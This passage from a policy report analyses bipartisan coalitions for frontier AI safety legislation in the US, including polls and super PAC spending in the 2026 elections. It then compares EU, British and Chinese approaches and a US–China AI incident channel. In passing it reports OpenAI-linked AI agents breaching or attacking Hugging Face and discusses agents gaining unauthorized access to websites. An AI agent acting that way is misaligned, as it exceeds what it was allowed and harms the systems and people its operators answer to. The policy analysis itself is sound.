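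The statement showed politicians that opposition to superintelligence was respectable in both parties. But when Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence 11 months later, their best-known ally was Khanna, another Democrat. Their ban would be permanent, while the statement called for a conditional one, so a signatory could oppose the bill without contradiction. No prominent Republican had introduced a bill for a conditional ban.

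### What brought the allies together

Five mechanisms recur in these cases, though not equally.

| Mechanism | Moratorium defeat | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common opponent | Strong: Cruz and the technology lobby | Large developers, but also many Democrats | Weak | AI companies building superintelligence |
| Deadline | Strong: Republican leaders wanted the budget bill passed by July 4 | End of the legislative session | End of the legislative session | None |
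| Separate reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted brokers | Advocacy groups, Bannon, Blackburn | Few who could persuade the opponents | Newsom's expert group | Future of Life Institute |
| Narrower demands | Deletion of one clause | Several concessions, but not enough | No audits, no shutdown duty, low penalties | One sentence without details |

A common opponent and a deadline mattered most in the Senate. Cruz had no time before the deadline to repair his compromise after Blackburn abandoned it, and his opponents did not need to write a proposal of their own. A deadline is less useful to a coalition trying to pass a bill, because its members still have to agree on the text, and SB 1047 failed even though it had a deadline.

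The allies had different reasons in all four cases, including the unsuccessful one. Different motives may be necessary for an alliance this broad, but they aren't enough to pass a law.

The two California bills are the most informative comparison because they had the same author and needed the same governor's signature. Between the two bills, Wiener narrowed his demands, a respected group of experts endorsed the general approach, and Congress declined to block state laws. All three changes happened within a year, so nobody can tell how much each affected the outcome. The narrower demands probably mattered a great deal, since Wiener dropped some of the provisions that would have exposed developers to the largest penalties and the closest outside checks.

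Experts alone have achieved less in Washington. A bipartisan House task force, which Obernolte co-chaired, published a report on AI in December 2024, but R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) observes that the report was often general and left important details for later. The institute compares AI with privacy, where both parties wanted a federal law but could not agree on preemption or liability. Newsom's experts also left others to draft a bill, but they were advising a governor who could sign it, in a state where one party controlled the legislature.

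## What keeps such coalitions together, and what splits them?

Supporters of a frontier safety law have to keep a cross-party alliance together through months of bargaining over the text. Voters, donors, party leaders and changes of majority can all split the alliance. Early experience in the states suggests that cooperation is easiest while a subject is new and the proposals are mild.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

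In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked why early state laws on AI drew support from both parties and what might end that support. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to answer an online survey, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states replied. They also examined the hearings, debates and votes behind AI regulations that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

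The parties mostly agreed on general questions. Of the legislators who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans). They disagreed much more about the role of government. Formal regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of expanding government's capacity and expertise in AI.

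The disagreements are better established than the agreements. Only about 2% of legislators replied to the survey, roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so it could easily have missed a real gap of 10 or 15 points between the parties. No legislators from California or Texas took part.

The cases show what happened when legislators had to vote.

| Law | Main requirement | Vote | What probably mattered |
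|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous | The sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews video job interviews | Broad support from both parties | A light duty that resembled ordinary privacy protection |
| Illinois, 2021 | Some employers must report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires | A small block of Republicans opposed it | A heavier duty and a focus on racial bias |
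| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition purchases by police and schools | Both parties, with Republicans divided | Academic witnesses in favor, little organized opposition |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers": how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy field the issue becomes attached to. In Idaho, supporters of the bill began by warning about racial bias, and opponents replied that the existing bail system was less fair than any algorithm. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency alone, which both sides could accept. A business that AI threatens can also bring Republicans to support regulation. The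 sponsor had help from the trade association for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants without bail.

The two Colorado laws illustrate what the researchers call "subsystem shopping", which means looking for a policy area where a proposal will meet less partisan resistance. By covering schools as well as police, the sponsors of the 2022 bill kept it from becoming another argument about criminal justice. Some vocal Republican opponents of the insurance bill voted for the 2022 bill. But the two bills also differed in their witnesses and in whether they regulated businesses or public agencies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the framing.

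Illinois offers the closest parallel to frontier AI. In 2019, both parties accepted a duty to notify job applicants about the use of AI, perhaps for incompatible reasons. Democrats could see it as a first step toward stronger rules, and Republicans as a way to make AI hiring respectable and avoid those rules. Jacobson and colleagues call this a possible "pseudo-consensus". Two years later, a reporting duty drew Republican opposition, even though it had no enforcement provisions and one Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water".

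Frontier safety bills avoid some of these triggers, since few people connect a runaway AI agent with racial justice or policing. But audits, a new under secretary and a power to suspend models all give government a larger role, the issue that divided the legislators in 2021. Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they can't say how often a trigger keeps a bill from passing.

### Public opinion by party

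Voters in both parties want more AI regulation. In February and March 2026, 65% of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a second wave from June and July, with mostly the same respondents.

| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
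|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, February–March | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| The same, June–July | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area, February–March | 49% | 57% | 39% |
| The same, June–July | 61% | 69% | 54% |
| Federal government should take the lead, February–March | 52% | 57% | 47% |
| State governments should take the lead, February–March | 15% | 15% | 15% |

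The increase in demand for regulation is small enough to be chance, but the increase in opposition to data centers is not. The poll's interviews ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, so they can't show whether the disclosure changed anyone's mind.

Voters are less sharply divided by party over preemption than their representatives are. In a poll, only 15% of respondents from each party wanted the states to take the lead, and a third of all respondents were unsure. The poll did not ask whether the federal government should cancel state laws, which someone could oppose while still wanting it to lead.

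Most people also supported AI rules in at least one poll that mentioned a downside. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). But slower development is an abstract sacrifice for most people. The question did not mention higher prices, a lost job or a Chinese lead, which opponents of regulation warn about. A poll that Mitchell cites offered an even easier choice, in which more than 80% of likely voters supported guardrails and 10% wanted companies to innovate without restrictions. Someone who favors a voluntary accord could have chosen guardrails.

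Evidence on how highly voters rank AI among other issues is weaker and mostly concerns data centers. Wisconsin voters in a Marquette poll strongly opposed data centers but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A member of Congress can therefore disappoint voters on AI and still keep their support because of other issues.

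Opinion on AI regulation is also more partisan than these majorities suggest. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but only about ten points smaller than the gap on immigration. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, reversing the earlier pattern. If confidence depends on who is president, voters may support a strong AI regulator under one administration and distrust it under the next.

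### What the political committees bought

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, took opposite sides in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wanted a light federal framework instead of state rules. Public First supported candidates who want more oversight. Its founders are former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. The table combines results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with donor information from Citation Needed's campaign finance tracker, *Leading the Future*, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

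| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, half of the $80 million that its nonprofit arm had raised by September |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48, of whom 41 won | 17, of whom 10 won |
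| New York primary of Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are not comparable because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI, and two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count.

Leading the Future said at the start of the campaign that donors had committed $140 million, but its filings show less. Its first report to the Federal Election Commission listed receipts of $50.1 million for August to December 2025. Citation Needed puts the main committee's receipts for the whole campaign at $75.1 million, nearly all of it from the four people in the table. It also counts $37.3 million in independent expenditures (spending to support or oppose particular federal candidates). Of this, $18.8 million supported Republicans, $10.3 million supported Democrats and $8.2 million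 opposed one Democrat, Bores. The $54 million total probably includes other spending, such as advertisements in the race for governor of Florida.

Public First's donors are harder to trace. Its Republican committee, Defending Our Values, had made $7.88 million in independent expenditures by December 1, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. About 94% of the money it had raised by the end of September came from the nonprofit Public First Action. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that this nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, Build American AI.

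The Bores race shows how money could discourage a legislator from sponsoring a safety bill. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first major target. He lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June, but his side spent almost twice as much as the other, so money alone doesn't explain the result. The campaign also cost Leading the Future donations. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Some OpenAI staff were already funding the other side. They and employees of Anthropic and Google gave Public First's super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

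Donations did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Public First had also run advertisements for him, praising his apparent opposition to preemption. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Many voters would not have known that the spending was about AI. One of the network's first advertisements, for a Texas Republican, praised American technology investment without mentioning AI.

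Both networks fund candidates in both parties, which gives politicians a reason not to treat AI as a party issue. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered supportive of AI security and accountability. A Republican who works with Democrats on a safety bill can now expect some financial help if the industry spends against them. That help is not always enough, since several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

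Outside money could do most damage to an alliance in primaries, where a challenger can accuse a bill's sponsor of conceding too much to the other party. Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries, and both networks largely stayed out of general elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's committees spent about $5.2 million on Republican senator Darline Graham. Nearly half of that came from a new committee, Building the Future, which spent on no other candidate, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

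### Trump and his Republican allies

When Trump spoke against AI regulation in September 2026 and suggested he might not sign a new law, Republicans who had already sponsored AI bills mostly kept going. Obernolte and Franklin, two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, signed a letter that month asking House leaders to act quickly. Hawley kept pressing for a vote on his testing bill. In November Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety. These members had already taken public positions that would have been embarrassing to abandon.

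Trump may have had more influence on Republicans who control the schedule or had not yet committed themselves. Speaker Johnson urged Congress not to rush, a Republican senator blocked Warner's bill, and the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune proposal dropped out of public discussion. Trump's statements may have contributed, but the three negotiators had also not settled how much power to give the government. Even if a veto threat changes nobody's mind about a bill, it gives Republicans a reason not to vote for it, because they would risk a primary challenge over a bill that won't become law.

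Republican politicians had a more immediate reason to disagree with Trump on data centers. He said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data center, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, and many Republican candidates moved away from unrestricted construction before the election. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes how Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new permits. Abbott still lost, as did Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whose opponent attacked him for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. Republicans can't easily tell from these defeats whether breaking with Trump sooner would have helped.

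### What voters decided in November

Many Democrats took their victory as a mandate to confront AI companies. Representative Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". The evidence most often cited is an NBC exit poll, but accounts of it differ. Lau and colleagues, in their November review, and The Free Press Journal say 56% of voters described AI and data centers together as a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, while Nazzaro and Frazin say those voters were describing data centers.

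People oppose data centers for many reasons. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in The Conversation, 65% opposed having one in their community, including 52% of Republicans. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of local life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Someone who opposes a data center out of concern for the local water supply may have no opinion about outside audits of frontier models.

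Opponents of data centers in that survey preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and a link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that data centers changed votes, since people may adopt the views of candidates they already like. The exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly Republican. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, voters' main concerns were the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy.

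Local ballot measures are clearer evidence, because voters could restrict data centers without choosing a party, and they did so in 40 of 41 cases by The Conversation's count. Two-thirds of voters also told NBC that AI itself would do society more harm than good. Congress has good reason to think that voters want action on AI, but not that they have chosen between the FRONTIER Act and its rivals.

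### What the new majorities change

The Democratic gains change how many Republican votes a bill needs. The table uses Lau and colleagues' minimum of 259 House and 56 Senate seats, and assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

| Stage | Votes required | Republicans required |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |
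| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

In the outgoing Senate, the Democratic caucus had 47 members and needed 13 Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Democrats can now offer Republicans fewer concessions and still pass a bill through Congress. To make it law, they need either Trump's signature or 42 Republican votes across the two chambers to override his veto. Democrats who want a law in 2027 have to write a bill he would sign, but some might prefer a strict bill that he vetoes so they can campaign on it in 2028.

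Democrats already show signs of asking for more. Trahan is willing to revise the preemption clause without Obernolte. Scott Wiener, who gave up audits to pass SB 53 in California, enters the House in January with a plan for independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them, according to Crowell & Moring. Jacobson and colleagues suggested that Democrats accept mild rules when stronger ones seem unlikely to pass. If so, an alliance formed around mild rules becomes less stable as Democrats gain power.

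Democratic gains in the states add to this pressure. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and won full control of six more state governments. They would now give up more by accepting federal preemption, because those states could pass their own frontier AI laws. Companies that expect such laws have more reason to accept a strict federal standard in exchange for uniform rules. The two sides could reach a bargain, but only if Democrats think a federal law is worth more than what their states could do alone.

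Democrats can also hold investigations without any Republican votes. They plan to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about the number of subpoenas they would issue. Hearings could produce facts that both parties use in legislation, but they could also make companies and Republicans defensive if they look like punishment for supporting Trump.

### What holds the allies together

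Joint sponsorship gives each party a colleague who can explain the bill to the other side. Trahan told Hendrix that she and Obernolte did not begin their negotiation with preemption, the subject most likely to end it. But such a partnership lasts only while each member needs the other, and it does little to persuade colleagues who dislike the text. Ted Lieu had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte, yet he and the other leaders of the Democratic AI commission rejected the June draft.

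Three months later, Lieu and Valerie Foushee, another of the commission's leaders, signed a letter with both of the draft's authors. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, organized the letter, which seven Democrats and three Republicans signed. ExecutiveGov reports that the signatories cited the independent findings on the Hugging Face breach, along with incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and argued that voluntary reporting was not enough. They asked House leaders to speed up bipartisan AI bills that committees had already approved. One bill they named, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for public reporting on training data and algorithms.

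According to ExecutiveGov, the letter did not address preemption. This allowed people who had fought over preemption in June to agree in September on urgency and on a list of other bills. The letter did not resolve the earlier dispute, and only ten of the House's 435 members signed it.

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November, could make such cooperation more regular. Moran leads it with Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and more than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. The caucus cannot pass laws or compel testimony. Although no emergency has tested this yet, members of both parties would start from the same account of an incident before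 they argued about the remedy.

Repeated incidents give these alliances a reason to meet again. The Hugging Face breach prompted the September letter and gave members of both parties an example not tied to either party. But incidents also put more pressure on members to choose a remedy. After the same breach, Obernolte stressed federal testing, Lieu proposed a shutdown power and Sanders later proposed a ban. Jacobson and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as vague risks turn into concrete ones, because legislators then have to say what government should do about them.

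Members may also hold an alliance together by trading concessions. In April, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI told Mitchell that supporters of preemption could win over conservative child-safety groups only by including protections for children. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another supporter of AI development, wanted a deal in which "everybody can claim to have won something". The parties to such a trade don't need to share a view of AI, but each has to trust the other to keep its side of the deal. Senator Blackburn's experience with the 2025 compromise is a reason for caution, because its child-safety exemptions proved weaker than they looked.

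### Why blocking has been easier

Opponents can stop a bill by defeating it at any one stage. Suppose a bill has to get through a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee, the Senate's 60-vote threshold, a negotiation over differences between the chambers, and the president's signature. If it has an 80% chance at each of these six stages, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 26% chance of becoming law. In practice the outcomes are linked, since a popular bill tends to do well at every stage, but a single determined committee chair or a president can still stop it.

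Opponents also don't need an alternative, as the moratorium vote showed. The FRONTIER Act's drafters, by contrast, have to settle what states may still do, and that question has divided them. Political money also favors blocking bills over passing them. NDTV Profit points out that access to a few lawmakers can be enough to stop or weaken a bill, while advocates of regulation need majorities in both chambers.

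Neither side of the AI debate has consistently prevailed in Congress. Industry's allies failed to use the 2025 budget bill, and later that year's defense bill, to block state AI laws, and safety advocates have failed to pass a federal law on frontier AI. Party polarization does not fully explain these failures, because the alliance that defeated the moratorium on state laws included both Republicans and Democrats. The stronger explanation is that a bill can fail at many points in Congress, and that frontier AI bills reopen the question of whether states or the federal government should regulate.

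Other technology bills have advanced when that question was less prominent. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs that data centers create. In the House, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Export controls are already a federal responsibility, so the limits would take no authority from the states. Neither measure had become law by the start of December, but both had support the FRONTIER Act still lacked. Its sponsors could try to attach some of their provisions to a bill Congress has to pass, though that failed for the moratorium's supporters.

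## Does the pattern hold outside the United States?

The hurdles in Congress and the dispute over state laws are particular to American institutions. If other governments also find it easier to agree on information and emergency planning than on binding rules, American politics can't fully explain the pattern.

The division recurs elsewhere, though not always in the same form. The European Union has binding rules but still argues about how burdensome they should be. Britain has a respected testing institute but no law on frontier AI. China requires companies to check the content their models produce but leaves tests for catastrophic risk largely voluntary.

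### How Europe wrote its code of practice

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Every company that offers a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattacks.

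Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they meet these duties. The European Commission describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared with interested groups. Thirteen experts drafted it, according to Outlook Business, an Indian magazine. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out in July 2025.

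One change between the drafts matters to the dispute between the Ethics and Alignment camps. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The final version leaves it off the list that applies to all developers, which has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

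Some concerns also fared better than others at an earlier stage of European lawmaking. In his master's thesis, Lake compared the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the final Act. He found clusters of shared beliefs that cut across companies, advocacy groups and public authorities. Proposals about oversight and administrative responsibility were more visible in the Act than broad ethical or strategic arguments. Lake argues that this is because EU legislators need duties that officials can enforce. Because the thesis compares texts, it can't show that any submission changed the law. But his explanation fits the wide support for audits and incident reports, which are easier to write into law than a general demand for fairness.

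*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese and American rules. A developer that follows the code's safety chapter writes a safety framework before putting a model on the market. The developer sorts dangerous abilities into tiers, including at least one beyond what current models can do, and estimates when its models might exceed the highest tier they have reached. It has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day deadline falls between New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days.

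### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

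xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. This is the reverse of what the American debate would suggest, since xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and rejected the one on documenting its models. Companies that support "transparency" may have safety plans in mind, not a summary of training data that copyright holders could use against them.

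Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies are under some pressure to sign, because those that don't must prove their compliance another way, but Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline.

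### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the hypothetical developer with $600 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be at least $18 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

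The European Commission's AI Office began by sending developers a "Simple request for information" on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law firm represents such companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

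Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some of the recipients were Chinese and that a request does not establish a violation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

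On September 11, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Like an American shutdown order, a recall could not reach weights that people have already downloaded.

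The argument over how much to regulate continued after the EU passed its law. In the same summer, the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, had already described a European shift from safety toward competitiveness and attributed it to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth. The EU did not postpone the frontier duties, perhaps because they apply to only a few companies, most of them foreign.

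### Britain without a frontier law

Britain, like the United States, relies on voluntary testing. In 2023, the government founded UK AISI and persuaded 27 other countries and the EU to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

It has not done so. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the government instead tried to attract American investment and bring its business rules closer to American ones. A government update on AI policy on September 7, 2026, listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both chambers and several parties, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee based its call on severe risks to human rights. Its bill would therefore cover much more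 than catastrophic risk, so a minister could accept the case for a frontier AI law without accepting the case for the committee's bill.

Labour won a large majority in the House of Commons in 2024, so a lack of votes can't explain why Britain has no frontier AI law. Chatham House's economic explanation is more convincing, because a government that wants American companies to invest has a reason to keep its testing voluntary.

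### China's emergency-management approach

Chinese officials treat AI partly as an emergency management problem. China's National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

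TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has applied the four phases of the country's emergency law to generative AI. Its September 2025 guidelines, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, recommend the following:

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Companies invest in emergency plans and protections before anything goes wrong.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** They watch a model's inputs and outputs continuously, with automated tools.
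3. **Response and rescue.** They act quickly on an incident, which the guidelines sort into ten types and four levels of severity.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** They review how well they responded.

China also has binding rules. Under 2023 measures, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before release. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. This is closer to government approval than anything in the FRONTIER Act. But Zhang and colleagues observe that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and they recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risk.

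For now, companies mostly promise to do such tests themselves. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. Outsiders therefore have even less to check than they do in the safety plans that American companies publish.

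Zhang and colleagues see a broad Chinese consensus on preparing for AI emergencies and a global convergence on safety frameworks like those in California. They also advocate such frameworks, and much of their evidence comes from official documents. People in China cannot oppose government policy as openly as NetChoice or the ACLU can in Washington, so the lack of public dispute is weak evidence of agreement.

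### The November 2026 report on frontier risks

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers a wider comparison. The conference began in 2014 as an annual event organized by China's internet regulator and is now an international organization based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, led the report. The contributors include Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and several European researchers, but none of the leading American developers. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself.

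According to its explanatory note, the report gives scholarly assessments and does not represent the position of any country. It is therefore not Chinese policy, although companies and institutes close to the government helped produce it.

The researchers looked for public evidence, up to the end of August 2026, of how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks. The table shows how many countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for some of the 22 things the researchers examined.

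| Arrangement | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modeling | 11 |
| Public disclosure and records of safety commitments | 10 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |

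Controls on deployment are the rarest measure, which fits the American pattern. Incident reporting is almost as rare, even though the experts in the 2024 survey rated it the most effective measure. A government can easily support incident reporting, but running a scheme requires a legal definition of an incident, an office to receive the reports and companies willing to admit failures. The counts depend on public documents, so they could miss a confidential emergency plan. The researchers also warn against using their sample to rank countries.

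The report recommends caution in both researching and deploying superintelligence "until adequate safety and controllability have been established". Like the Statement on Superintelligence, it leaves open who would decide when that condition is met. It also excludes military AI, where governments have the most reason to hide what they are doing.

### The US–China incident channel

On September 25, 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ in small ways:

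| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two governments probably intend the same thing. If an American official later took the term literally, the channel would cover only systems more capable than people, and might exclude agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Neither government defined "incident" in these statements.

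In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in the United States that the US and China had launched an AI dialogue and planned to let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

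In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

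Chinese regulations require some incident reporting, while the United States has no federal reporting requirement for frontier developers. American officials might therefore learn of an incident too late to warn anyone, as the slow notice in the Medicare case suggests. Congress is divided over which events companies must report, and the outcome could decide how useful the channel is.

Some observers see a deeper agreement. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security policy center, lists four dangers that "nobody disputes": cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. However, it also calls the last of these the most debated. The list closely matches the four risks in the European code, which supports the claim that governments worry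 about similar things. But the article counts voluntary frameworks, draft bills and laws as evidence of convergence, so it shows agreement on the problem more than on any measure. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that U.S.-China relations would allow.

### What scientists can agree on

Scientists from rival countries have agreed in more detail, mainly by avoiding decisions about policy. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts contribute, and a panel nominated largely by governments advises the writers, who decide what goes in. The report reviews the evidence on what AI can do, its risks and how well safeguards work, without recommending particular policies. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions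 and systemic risks, and notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

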